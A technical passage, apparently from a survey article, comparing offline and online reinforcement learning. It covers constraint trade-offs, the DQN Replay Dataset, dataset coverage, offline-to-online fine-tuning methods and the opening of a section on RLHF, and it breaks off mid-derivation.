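A constraint that is tight enough to prevent false values also limits how far the policy can improve on a weak behaviour policy. The theory behind BEAR expresses this as a bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one. If the learner may choose only from a set of policies $\Pi$, the gap is at most

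$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\delta \;+\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)$$

Here $\delta$ is the average error in fitting the Q-function's targets, and $C(\Pi)$ measures how far policies in the permitted set $\Pi$ can stray from the data. $\alpha(\Pi)$, which is not the $\alpha$ in CQL's loss, measures how much value the learner loses because $\Pi$ excludes better policies. Allowing more policies raises $C$ and lowers $\alpha$.

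Some invented numbers show the effect. Let $\gamma$ be 0.99 and $\delta$ be 0.0001.

| Constraint | $C(\Pi)$ | $\alpha(\Pi)$ | Loss from value errors | Loss from excluded policies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Moderate | 5 | 0.02 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Loose | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The constraint works best at an intermediate strength, which depends on the dataset. A tight constraint excludes almost nothing of value if the behaviour policy is already excellent, but it excludes most of what the learner needs if that policy is poor.

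CQL has no explicit constraint, but it pays a similar price. Kumar and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, its penalty amounts to subtracting $\alpha D$ from the reward at each step, where

$$D = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

For a policy that always takes one action, $D$ is $1/\beta - 1$. This is about 0.11 if the behaviour policy took that action 90% of the time, and 99 if it took it 1% of the time. CQL therefore chooses a rare action over a common one only if the rare action is much better, so it can reject the best action if it is rare and only slightly better. IQL has the same problem at moderate settings of $\tau$, as its low estimate for the rare good action showed.

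Methods that constrain the policy may score poorly on weak data because the data lacks the necessary information, but in some cases the constraint is the more likely cause. On HalfCheetah's random data, offline SAC scored 30.5 with no protection against unseen actions, while TD3+BC scored 10.2. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different papers and different base algorithms, but it agrees with the finding in "A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning" that TD3 could do well on some random datasets without the imitation term. On the mixtures of random and expert episodes, the data contained the necessary actions, but BEAR still failed to make good use of them.

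It is hard to tell from a dataset alone how close the policy should stay to the data. TD3+BC gets reasonable results on many tasks with one default setting for this, which reduces the need for tuning, but a single setting can't suit both a random agent's data and an expert's. Trying several settings in the environment and keeping the best would help, but that is online interaction.

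## What larger and more varied datasets change

Constraints and penalties compensate for gaps in a dataset, so an ordinary algorithm might not need them if the gaps were small enough. The strongest evidence against a general advantage for online learning comes from an experiment that trained standard Atari algorithms offline on an unusually rich dataset.

### The complete history of a DQN agent

Agarwal and colleagues trained DQN online on 60 Atari games with a 25% probability of sticky actions. Each run lasted 200 million frames, and they saved every transition. The agent chooses an action once every four frames, so each run produced about 50 million transitions. They trained five agents per game, each from a different random starting network, which gave 300 datasets. Together these form the DQN Replay Dataset, which records each agent's play at every stage from random play to its final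 skill.

They then trained new agents offline on these records without constraining them to stay near the data. The offline agents were trained for five times as many updates as the online DQN. The scores below are medians over the 60 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and the fully trained online DQN is 100%.

| Algorithm | Training | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Online | 100% |
| DQN | Offline | 83.4% |
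| QR-DQN | Offline | 118.9% |
| REM | Offline | 123.8% |

Agarwal and colleagues introduced REM, short for Random Ensemble Mixture, in the same work. It keeps several value estimates $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ and draws new random weights $w_k$, which add up to 1, at each training step. It then trains the mixture

$$Q_w(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, Q_k(s,a)$$

in the same way that DQN trains a single estimate, and uses the mixture in the target as well.

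Mixing value estimates can reduce overestimation. Suppose two estimates both value a familiar action in the next state at 6, but value an unfamiliar one at 9 and 3. If each estimate takes its own maximum, the results are 9 and 6, which average 7.5. A mixture values the unfamiliar action at $3 + 6w$, where $w$ is the weight on the higher estimate, so that action has the higher value only when $w$ is above one half. If all values of $w$ are equally likely, the maximum averages 6.75. In this example, mixing halves the upward bias from 1.5 to 0.75.

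### What the Atari scores compare

The scores of 118.9% and 123.8% come from comparing newer algorithms trained offline with an older one trained online. Only the two DQN scores allow a comparison with the same algorithm, and the offline agent trails by about 17 points despite having all of the online agent's data and making more updates. The experiment therefore supports the usual claim that online learning does better when both agents use the same algorithm, but contradicts it if the offline agent may use a better one.

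Agarwal and colleagues also found that offline REM improved on DQN by more than fully trained online C51 did. C51 is a stronger online agent that, like QR-DQN, estimates the whole spread of possible returns. C51 made fewer updates and is a different algorithm, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interaction, but a practitioner with the DQN Replay Dataset could have matched or beaten a good online agent of the time without playing any games during training.

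The researchers did, however, play the games to find each offline agent's best average score, which is another case of hidden interaction. The dataset also exists only because another agent had already interacted with each game for 50 million steps.

### Is it the size or the variety?

To test the effect of dataset size, Agarwal and colleagues trained QR-DQN and REM on a random 10% of the data, about 5 million transitions per run. Both still roughly matched the fully trained DQN. Because the sample was random, it still contained play from every stage of training.

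They also trained the algorithms on only the first 20 million frames of each run. This is again about 5 million transitions, but from when the agent was much weaker. QR-DQN and REM outperformed the best policy in that data, so improving on the data didn't require recordings of a fully trained agent.

In the single-policy Atari experiment of 2019, QR-DQN had 10 million transitions, twice as many as in either of these tests, and generally scored below the policy that produced the data. So the number of transitions can't be the whole explanation. A DQN agent's policy changes throughout training, so its history contains a wider range of actions in similar states, with their results, than data from a finished policy with some random actions mixed in. The earlier finding that a larger replay buffer delays a passive agent's decline fits either explanation, because a larger buffer holds both more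 transitions and data from more policies.

Dataset size matters more when data are scarce. For example, QR-DQN did very poorly on Q\*bert when trained on only 1% of the DQN data. The choice of algorithm matters too, since DQN and REM were trained on identical data and their results differed by 40 points.

### Measuring quality and coverage separately

A training history contains both good play and varied play, so results on it don't reveal which of them an algorithm needs. Schweighofer and colleagues (2022), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two properties separately. Quality (TQ) is the average score of the recorded episodes, normalised so that random play gets 0 and the expert, the best policy that an online DQN found, gets 1 instead of 100. If random play earns 10 points, the expert earns 110 and the recorded episodes average 60, TQ is 0.5. Coverage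 (SACo) is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset divided by the number in a training history of the same size. If the dataset has 30,000 distinct pairs and the training history has 40,000, SACo is 0.75.

The researchers used six small deterministic environments, including simplified Atari games and grid worlds. In each, they recorded five datasets: one from a random policy, one from an expert, one from an expert that took random actions 20% of the time, one that mixed 80% random data with 20% expert data, and one containing a full training history. Repeating this five times gave 150 datasets. They trained nine algorithms on each dataset with five random seeds, for 6,750 runs in all.

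Expert data had high quality and low coverage, while the random data and the mixture had low quality and high coverage. Training histories balanced the two well, which helps explain why so many algorithms do well on them.

| Algorithms | Data on which they did well |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | High quality |
| DQN, QR-DQN and REM | High coverage |
| BCQ, CQL and CRR | High quality, high coverage, or a moderate amount of each |

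CRR imitates only the recorded actions that its Q-function rates well. Like BCQ and CQL, it did much better than the DQN family on high-quality data with low coverage. These results explain why the two Atari experiments seemed to conflict. QR-DQN and REM need the coverage found in a DQN's training history, which is mostly missing from data collected by a single policy.

SACo is a crude measure, however, because it gives recorded pairs that no good policy would visit as much weight as pairs on the way to the goal. According to the theory of pessimism, the pairs on a good policy's path matter most, at least for a cautious learner. Schweighofer and colleagues also judged each run by the best policy it produced at any point in training, which they could identify only by testing in the environment.

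Their results agree with *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On*, which found that both diversity and examples of high returns are crucial. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) reports that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data can beat behaviour cloning on expert data, especially in long tasks. One likely reason is that noisy episodes include recoveries from mistakes, which expert episodes rarely show.

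### Exploring before there is a task

Most benchmark datasets come from agents that were trying to do the task on which researchers later test the learner. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, gathered data with no task at all. Their procedure has three steps:

1. An agent explores a simulated environment, usually for a million steps, without any task reward. Most of the exploration methods give it an internal reward, for example for reaching states that its own model predicts badly.
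2. The researchers choose a task and compute the reward for every recorded transition.
3. An offline algorithm trains on the result.

The second step relies on ground-truth reward. Because the reward is a known formula, it can score any transition, including those recorded before anyone chose the task.

Yarats and colleagues compared behaviour cloning, TD3+BC, CQL, CRR and ordinary TD3. Ordinary TD3 usually did best, even though it has no protection against unfamiliar actions. They suggest that the varied data reduced extrapolation error and let the agent combine parts of different episodes more freely. This reverses the usual ranking on D4RL, where TD3 without its imitation term failed on most datasets.

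Across standing, walking, running and flipping tasks with a simulated walker, TD3 performed 106% better on average when trained on exploratory data than on the replay buffer of an agent that had learned only to stand. So the result mainly shows that exploratory data is more useful for new tasks. A single exploratory dataset was enough for TD3 to nearly solve both standing and walking, but running remained further from the best possible performance.

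Results on other robots show that varied data helps only if it includes useful behaviour. Offline learning from exploratory data matched or exceeded online learning on swinging up a pole and reaching with a robot arm. It fell well short on a running task with the simulated cheetah, probably because the exploration methods rarely found fast ways to run. With the robot arm, purely random actions produced better data than any of the exploration methods, which had driven the arm into positions outside its workspace where there was little reward.

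The researchers mixed exploratory data with data from an agent pursuing one task, keeping the total at a million transitions. With 25% exploratory data, TD3 did almost as well on a new task as with 100%. On the original task, a relatively small share of exploratory data was enough for TD3 to match the score that TD3+BC got from purely task-specific data.

TD3+BC didn't benefit from the mixture. Its imitation term pulls the policy towards recorded actions, which helps only if those actions were useful for the task at hand. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the same conflict when it added data from other tasks. The added data significantly lowered the performance of TD3+BC, IQL and AWAC (a weighted-imitation method), by more than 50% on a simulated humanoid, but significantly improved plain TD3. All the agents in that test had small networks with two hidden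 layers, so limited capacity may account for part of the drop.

These experiments weaken the case that offline learning needs special algorithms, but they still depend on an exploring agent that takes a million steps in the environment before offline training, without information about what the data will be used for. When Yarats and colleagues increased the walker data from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, every algorithm improved, but the gains on running began to level off before the agents reached the best possible performance.

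### Levels the agent has never seen

An agent may also face an environment that differs from the one in its data. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. The offline agents trained on data from 200 levels of each game, then played 100 new ones. The data were a million transitions from agents fully trained online with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm.

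Every offline method scored below PPO on both the training levels and the new ones. Behaviour cloning did better than BCQ, CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer. Its lead is unsurprising with expert data, so the researchers also made a mixture in which half of the transitions came from a PPO agent with 50% of the expert's performance. Behaviour cloning was still the best offline method on the new levels.

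When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested the offline algorithms on a single level, the algorithms matched or beat behaviour cloning on most games with mixed data and performed about as well as PPO on most games with expert data. They began to struggle when they had to learn many levels at once. On the mixed data, every method's score dropped by about the same amount from training levels to new levels, which suggests that the Q-function methods scored lower on new levels largely because they had learned the training levels less well.

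PPO's lead over the offline agents doesn't isolate the effect of interaction, because their training data also differed. PPO learned from its whole training run, including its mistakes, while the expert dataset contained only play from the fully trained agent. Offline agents trained on PPO's complete history might have come closer to its performance.

Mediratta and colleagues also varied the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000. Training on more levels significantly improved all the offline methods' performance on new levels, while collecting more data alone did not. Variety here means more situations to learn from. In the Atari experiments it mostly meant more actions tried in similar situations, which a dataset can have without covering many situations. Behaviour cloning also performed best on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agents learned from human demonstrations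 and had to follow new instructions.

The ranking of the offline methods may depend on the data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested teams of agents on held-out tasks in four environments, and an offline reinforcement learning method beat behaviour cloning in each. The paper suggests this is because it used varied replay data, while the Procgen study used purely expert data. Behaviour cloning also won on the Procgen study's mixed dataset, so this can't be the full explanation, but that dataset came from only two snapshots of each PPO agent and was probably much less varied than a replay buffer.

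### One billion transitions

Park and colleagues tested whether offline learning needs only a large and varied enough dataset to solve almost any task. They used the long robot tasks described earlier, with datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. Scripted controllers produced the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places in a maze. The largest manipulation datasets contained about a million episodes.

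The success rates of the four standard methods often leveled off far below 100%, even as the data grew a thousandfold. Poor coverage is an unlikely cause, because the same algorithms learned well from the same kind of data when there were two cubes instead of eight, or 16 buttons instead of 20. The researchers also tried nine changes to the best of the methods, including Transformers, more Q-networks and five times as much training. Some helped in the humanoid maze, but none solved the problem in general.

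CRL, one of the four methods, did significantly better than the others in the humanoid maze. It learns values without bootstrapping, by contrasting states that an agent did and didn't go on to reach. Its result fits the researchers' view that the main obstacle is the length of the tasks and the chain of estimates needed to cover it.

Their simulated combination lock shows how errors build up along that chain. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the lock opens. One-step Q-learning fitted its own targets about as well as the version that sums 64 real rewards, which suggests that its values were less accurate because errors built up along the chain. The errors also grew with distance from the end of the lock.

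For example, suppose that each backup adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction. The error reaches about 41 over 4,096 backups, but 0.64 over 64 backups. At the first position of the lock, a wrong choice wastes one step, so the true values of the two actions differ by 1. An error of 41 is harmless if it affects both actions equally, but if the two actions' errors differ by more than 1, the agent may prefer the wrong action.

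### Shortening the chain

The longer-step version uses an $n$-step return, which replaces the usual target with

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n)$$

Only the last term is an estimate, but the $n$ rewards come from whatever the recorded agent did. If it took a good first action and then wasted ten steps, all ten lower the target for the first action. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, the method assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches.

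A long task is also hard for the policy, even when the value estimates are perfect. The best next movement may depend on a goal at the far side of a maze, and a single network has to learn this dependence for every pair of position and goal. A hierarchy splits the job between a high-level policy, which chooses a subgoal a limited number of steps ahead, and a low-level policy, which chooses the movements to reach it.

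Park and colleagues combined both ideas in SHARSA. It learns a model of the subgoals that recorded agents reached, generates several candidates and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It estimates these values with SARSA, using $n$-step returns, and its low-level policy imitates the recorded actions. Like BCQ, SHARSA chooses among candidates that resemble the data, but its candidates are subgoals instead of single actions.

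The two ways of shortening the chain helped on different tasks:

- **Adding $n$-step returns** to SAC+BC, an offline version of SAC with an imitation term, raised its success rate substantially on many tasks, with the same network and training objective.
- **Adding a hierarchy** to behaviour cloning helped on others, including the eight-cube task, where the standard methods had scored zero.
- **SHARSA and a close variant** were the only methods to make meaningful progress on all four tasks.

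No method fully solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and more data sometimes made the results worse. More data alone therefore can't be relied on to make up for a weak learning method. The experiments had no online agent for comparison, so they can't show how much interaction would have helped.

### What a short segment can hide

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that learning from short segments loses information that more data can't restore. In one example, the agent turns left or right at the start, then walks down a long corridor and earns a point at the end only if it turned left. If the learner sees only segments from the middle of the corridor, which show neither the turn nor the result, it can't distinguish the two choices, however many segments it has.

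In another example, the agent gets one point for each step on which it takes a greedy action, then a large penalty at the end if it ever took that action. A learner that adds up only the first 11 rewards will value greedy behaviour at 11 points. If the final penalty is 100, the true total is −89, while an agent that never takes the greedy action gets 0. More data would make the learner's estimate more precise but would not correct it, because the sum would still leave out the penalty.

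The paper calls a problem "H-sufficient" if segments of length $H$ contain enough information to identify the best policy. This condition is useful to check, but the examples are a weaker objection to the robot experiments than they may appear, because they assume that the learner ignores everything beyond the segment or never sees its beginning. An $n$-step return ends with an estimate of all later reward. In the greedy example, that estimate can carry the penalty back to earlier steps if the state records whether the agent has been greedy.

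The argument applies more directly to methods that cut episodes into windows and discard the rest, or that compress the state so much that different situations look the same. A hierarchy could fail the same way if its subgoals left out something that mattered later. For example, a subgoal that specifies only the robot's position is the same whether the robot arrives with or without a key.

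## What a little online interaction adds

Researchers can also train an agent offline and then let it interact with its environment. The improvement shows how much the agent failed to learn from the fixed data, although some of the gain may come from the extra training that the online phase usually includes.

### Twenty-eight thousand grasps

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) taught robot arms to pick objects out of a bin. Over four months, seven arms made 580,000 attempts. An arm gets a reward of 1 if it is holding an object at the end of an attempt, and a small penalty for each step it takes. The QT-Opt algorithm is a form of Q-learning for continuous actions without an actor network. To choose a movement, it draws 64 candidates, keeps the six with the highest estimated values, draws 64 more around those, and selects from the new set.

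An agent trained only on the recorded attempts picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. A later retrospective, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), reports 86%. The agent then collected its own data while it trained, and after 28,000 more grasps it succeeded 96% of the time. The new grasps increased the data by about 5% and eliminated roughly two-thirds of the failures. Each test involved about 700 attempts, so luck can't explain the difference.

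Adding offline grasps raised the success rate much less per grasp than adding online ones. The offline agent succeeded 78% of the time when trained on only the first 320,000 grasps, and the next 260,000 raised its success rate by nine points. The 28,000 online grasps raised it by nine more. This comparison is rough because the fine-tuned agent probably also received more training updates.

Kalashnikov and colleagues note that the online grasps were less varied than the recorded ones. They suggest that the agent tried movements it had overrated, and their failure quickly corrected its estimates. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

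In a simulated version of the task, better fixed data also helped a great deal. The data came from a scripted policy and a half-trained one, each of which succeeded about 30% of the time. An offline agent trained on 300,000 transitions from the scripted policy succeeded 20% of the time, and one trained on 300,000 from the half-trained one succeeded 37% of the time. With 150,000 from each, the success rate was 86%.

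Interaction can therefore help in two ways, by supplying new information about the environment and by correcting errors in the learner's own estimates. Both come from new transitions, so comparing scores before and after interaction can't separate them. One way to distinguish them is to test whether another agent's data would have helped as much. If a robot has no data on rolling objects, another robot's recordings of them will do. If it overestimates the value of a particular wrist movement, it needs data on that movement. It will collect this data by acting on its own estimates, whereas another robot may never try the movement.

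### Why agents often get worse first

Online fine-tuning often makes a good policy worse at first. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with CQL on D4RL's medium HalfCheetah data and then continued with ordinary SAC. When SAC trained only on the new transitions, the average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000.

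Once online, the agent soon reaches states that the offline data didn't cover, where its value estimates are wrong. Bootstrapping spreads these errors to other states before new data can correct them, and the policy then changes to fit the wrong values.

Training on old and new transitions together was more stable, but the agent improved slowly. If the buffer holds a million old transitions and 10,000 new ones, a random batch of 256 will contain only two or three new ones. Lee and colleagues therefore introduced balanced replay, which samples each transition in proportion to

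$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{on}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{off}}(s,a)}$$

Here $d_{\text{on}}$ and $d_{\text{off}}$ are the frequencies of the state-action pair in the online and offline data, and a neural network estimates their ratio. A pair that is twice as common online gets a weight of 2, while one that is a tenth as common gets 0.1. So the agent keeps using old data that resemble its current behaviour. With random Walker2d data, the agent soon stopped using the old transitions, but with medium-expert data they remained useful throughout.

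Their method also averages several pessimistic Q-functions, five of them in the running tasks. To test whether pessimism helps, they paired the same offline policy with either a CQL Q-function or one trained without pessimism. On random HalfCheetah data, both versions fine-tuned about equally well. On medium-expert data, the version without pessimism lost its skill, and its average return fell to zero at one point. Both versions started with the same policy and dataset, so the collapse must have come from the value estimates.

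Too much pessimism can also cause a drop. Suppose a good action is worth 80, but offline training has lowered its estimate to 30. The agent tries a mediocre action online and learns that it is worth 50. The mediocre action now looks better, so the policy gets worse until the good action's estimate recovers. Cal-QL, which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, modifies CQL so that the penalty doesn't push values below those of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy earns 60 in this example, the good action's estimate stays at 60 or above and the agent still prefers it.

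RLPD, a 2023 method from Ball and colleagues, avoids the problem by skipping offline training. It trains a new agent online, using a mixture of recorded data and the agent's own experience. The agent has no pretrained policy to damage, but it also starts without any skill.

### A valley between two good policies

Cal-QL doesn't prevent the drop under every online algorithm. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) trained agents with several offline methods and fine-tuned them with SAC. Performance fell sharply at the start of fine-tuning in three of four environments for Cal-QL, four of six for IQL and five of six for TD3+BC. This is a harder test than Cal-QL's usual one, because SAC omits the penalty that Cal-QL normally keeps during fine-tuning.

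More data didn't solve the problem. In two environments, de Lara and Shkurti generated increasingly large datasets with a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when offline agents had enough data to learn optimal policies, online fine-tuning quickly undid what they had learned. This result points to a mismatch between the offline solution and the online updates, since missing information can't explain a drop from an optimal policy.

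They propose that a region of bad policies separates the offline solution from the one that online training eventually finds. To look for it, they mixed the weights of the two networks:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{offline}} + t\,\theta_{\text{online}}$$

At $t = 0.5$, for example, every weight is halfway between its offline and online values. On a kitchen task and a door-opening task, every earlier method had mixed networks along this line that performed worse than the network at its start. On Hopper, three of the four methods showed no such dip, and the same three moved from offline to online training without a drop in performance. As de Lara and Shkurti acknowledge, real training doesn't follow a straight line, so the pattern supports their explanation without proving it.

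Their own method, SMAC, trains the Q-function offline so that

$$\nabla_a Q(s,a) \approx \alpha(s)\,\nabla_a \log \pi_{\mathcal D}(a|s)$$

The gradient on the right points towards actions that are more common in the data, particularly in successful episodes, and $\alpha(s)$ is a learned scale. If good recorded actions cluster around a motor command of 0.3, the estimated value should rise as the command approaches 0.3 from either side. The policy and values in SAC's optimal solution are related in a similar way, so the offline Q-function already has a shape that suits SAC's updates.

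SMAC avoided the initial drop in all six environments, with either SAC or TD3 as the online algorithm. With SAC, its total shortfall from the best observed performance during fine-tuning was 34% to 58% smaller than the strongest alternative's in four environments. SMAC's offline phase takes about three times as long as IQL's, but giving the strongest alternatives similar extra computation didn't close the gap on the kitchen task.

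### What offline data and interaction can do together

In 2022, Song and colleagues argued that combining offline data with a modest amount of online interaction can avoid the difficulties of using either alone. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, repeatedly fits a Q-function to both kinds of data, as Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) describe in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*.

A simple example shows why combining recorded data with online interaction can be powerful. An agent must press the correct one of two buttons in each of 20 rooms. A wrong button ends the episode, and the only reward comes after the last room. An agent without data that presses at random will succeed about once in a million episodes. An offline agent may have a recording of a successful episode but still overrate the wrong buttons, because the recording never shows them being pressed. If it can also act in the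 environment, each failure reveals one wrong button, so an agent that stores a separate value for each button needs at most 20 failures before it can follow the successful route.

If the recorded data include a good route, the learner doesn't have to find one by exploring. The data don't need to cover every mistake the learner might make, because interaction corrects its false value estimates.

### Before-and-after scores on hard tasks

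*One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning results for a new flow policy and several earlier methods. The new policy generates each action in one step and trains on the same combination of Q-values and imitation both offline and online. The scores below are success rates before and after the online phase.

| Task | RLPD | Cal-QL | FQL | One-step flow policy |
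|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench, giant ant maze | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 9 | 0 → 82 |
| OGBench, two cubes | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 40 → 92 | 3 → 95 |
| OGBench, 4×4 puzzle | 0 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 38 | 40 → 100 |
| OGBench, medium humanoid maze | 0 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 22 | 62 → 100 |
| D4RL, large ant maze | 0 → 93 | 32 → 97 | 66 → 84 | 80 → 94 |

The largest gains came where the flow policy had done worst offline. Wang and colleagues suggest that the offline dataset may have been the bottleneck in the giant maze, but that can't be the whole explanation, because CoDrift averaged 46% there without interaction. It also averaged 49% on the two-cube tasks without interaction, so the datasets evidently contained useful information that the one-step policy had failed to use.

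The "before" and "after" scores on the OGBench tasks may also cover different sets of variants. The flow policy's starting scores are identical to its averages over five variants of each task, while FQL's are not. The two largest gains would remain, because if five variants average 3%, none can exceed 15%.

RLPD solved the puzzle without offline training, which shows that an agent doesn't always need such training to benefit from offline data. But it made no progress on the two-cube task, where FQL and the flow policy both exceeded 90%. Cal-QL improved greatly on D4RL's maze but stayed at zero on all four OGBench tasks in the table. An online phase evidently helps only if the agent can reach some reward or already has value estimates that guide it there.

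These scores don't isolate the effect of interaction, because the agents also received more data and more training updates. An additional control would be to train an agent with the same number of extra updates on an equal amount of new data collected by another agent.

### Keeping the interaction budget fixed

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, Su, Luo and Zhang (2025) started agents without data and gave them a fixed total of 1.5 million environment steps to divide between online training, testing and fine-tuning. In one version, SAC trained for a million steps, and IQL then learned offline from SAC's complete history. The researchers used 50,000 steps to test IQL's policies during training and keep the best, then used the remaining 450,000 to fine-tune with IQL. They scaled the scores so that 100 is what SAC achieves after training for all 1.5 million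 steps.

| Task | SAC at 1.05 million steps | IQL trained on SAC's history | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 72.2 | 146.3 | 55.6 |
| Hammering a nail | 38.8 | 180.3 | 98.6 |
| Hopper | 115.2 | 108.4 | 102.5 |
| Walker2d | 96.0 | 82.8 | 88.1 |
| Ant | 94.5 | 92.5 | 85.1 |

On the kitchen and hammering tasks, offline learning learned a much better policy from the online agent's experience. The online agent had already encountered enough useful situations but hadn't learned well from them. Testing accounts for some of the gain. In a separate kitchen experiment with a total of a million steps, IQL scored 150.9 with some steps reserved for testing and 83.3 without.

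Fine-tuning then lowered the score on four of the five tasks, and the final policy was worse than SAC's on four of the five after the same total interaction. With a longer fine-tuning phase on Hopper, performance fell sharply, recovered, and passed its starting level within a million steps, so a short online phase may end before the agent recovers.

Cal-QL didn't solve the problem here. Its kitchen score fell from 114.8 to 41.2 during fine-tuning. Its Walker2d score rose from 12.7 to 68.3, still well below SAC's 100. Su and colleagues found that Cal-QL had learned poorly offline from their data, even when they used the original code. A large gain during fine-tuning can therefore reflect a weak starting policy.

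Bozkurt and colleagues asked which policy should receive the interaction budget. They trained 16 policies offline for each of 23 datasets, using four algorithms and four settings for each. They then allowed a million online transitions in total, with one-fifth reserved for evaluation. Their active method fits a line to each policy's recent scores and predicts its future score $\tilde v$, with an uncertainty $\tilde s$. It next trains the policy with the smallest value of

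$$\frac{v^* - \tilde v}{\tilde s}$$

where $v^*$ is the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 80. A policy with a forecast of 70 and an uncertainty of 5 gets a value of 2, while one with a forecast of 50 and an uncertainty of 30 gets 1. The method chooses the less certain policy because it has a better chance of setting a new record.

| Use of the interaction budget | Average score |
|---|---|
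| Best offline policy, without fine-tuning | 28.6 |
| Fine-tune one randomly chosen policy | 64.3 |
| Divide the budget equally among all 16 | 63.1 |
| Choose actively | 82.3 |

On this scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy that fine-tuning any of the candidates could have produced. All three fine-tuning strategies had the same amount of online interaction, so active choice scored 18 points higher than fine-tuning one policy because it used the interaction better.

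The increase from 28.6 is harder to interpret. The offline training was probably weak, because the best offline policies scored almost zero on Hopper's expert data, where imitation usually works well. A million transitions is also the size of many of the original datasets. The method struggled on Swimmer and Ant, where policies could train for a long time before improving.

### Exploration data or the agent's own data

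The experiments with learned world models come closer to separating the effect of new information from that of self-correction. Chen and colleagues found that passive DreamerV3 agents usually fell behind the active agent, but recovered when about 10% of their data came from their own play. They also tested whether better data from another agent could replace an agent's own play.

For this test, an active agent explored by seeking situations where the predictions of several learned models differed, and it separately trained a policy for the task. Passive agents that learned from the complete exploration dataset generally outperformed that task policy, and on some tasks they matched an ordinary online agent. Sufficiently broad data can therefore sometimes replace the self-correction that comes from acting.

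Exploration data weren't enough on harder tasks. On four-legged running and on picking up and placing an object, agents trained on pure exploration data did much worse than those trained on task data. Many of the recorded episodes had little to do with the task. A mixed objective kept the exploration closer to useful behaviour:

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{explore}}\,r_{\text{explore}}$$

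Equal weights improved performance on the running task, especially for passive agents. The best weights varied between tasks, so whoever collects a dataset would need some idea of the tasks later agents will face.

The agent's own data filled the gaps more efficiently. Chen and colleagues let a passive agent decide when to collect data by comparing its world model's error on new episodes with its error on recorded ones. If the error on new episodes was more than 1.35 times the error on recorded ones, the agent collected 2,000 transitions. Across 31 tasks, this added an average of 5.67% to the data and performed about as well as a fixed 10% schedule. Pick-and-place needed 9.8%, while the simplified Space Invaders needed only 0.5%.

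The passive agents made the same number of training updates as the active agent, so extra computation probably doesn't explain their recovery. The small increase in data probably doesn't explain it either, although the researchers didn't add the same amount of data from another agent to check.

However, 5.67% understates how much interaction the adaptive method used. It ran four test episodes after every 5,000 steps of a million-step training run. If each episode lasted 1,000 steps, the tests alone would take 800,000 steps. The agent didn't train on those episodes, but it needed them to find out where its world model was wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest testing less often, and they leave detecting these errors without interaction to future work.

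## What carries over to language models trained on human preferences

In the earlier experiments, the environment gave online agents a true reward when they tried something new. Most uses of a language model have no such environment, because there is no formula for a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead ask people to compare a limited number of answers and train the model on their choices. An online learner in RLHF can keep generating new answers, but usually no person judges them.

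### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually starts with a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each prompt $x$, they collect two responses and ask a person which is better. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, set out the standard assumption about these choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

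$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is a hidden reward that measures how good a response is. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, people prefer the first about 73% of the time.

Developers then train a network $r_\phi$, the reward model, to predict the recorded choices. For each pair, training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO maximises

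$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. Penalizing this divergence makes the policy less likely to produce strange responses that the reward model overrates.

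The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

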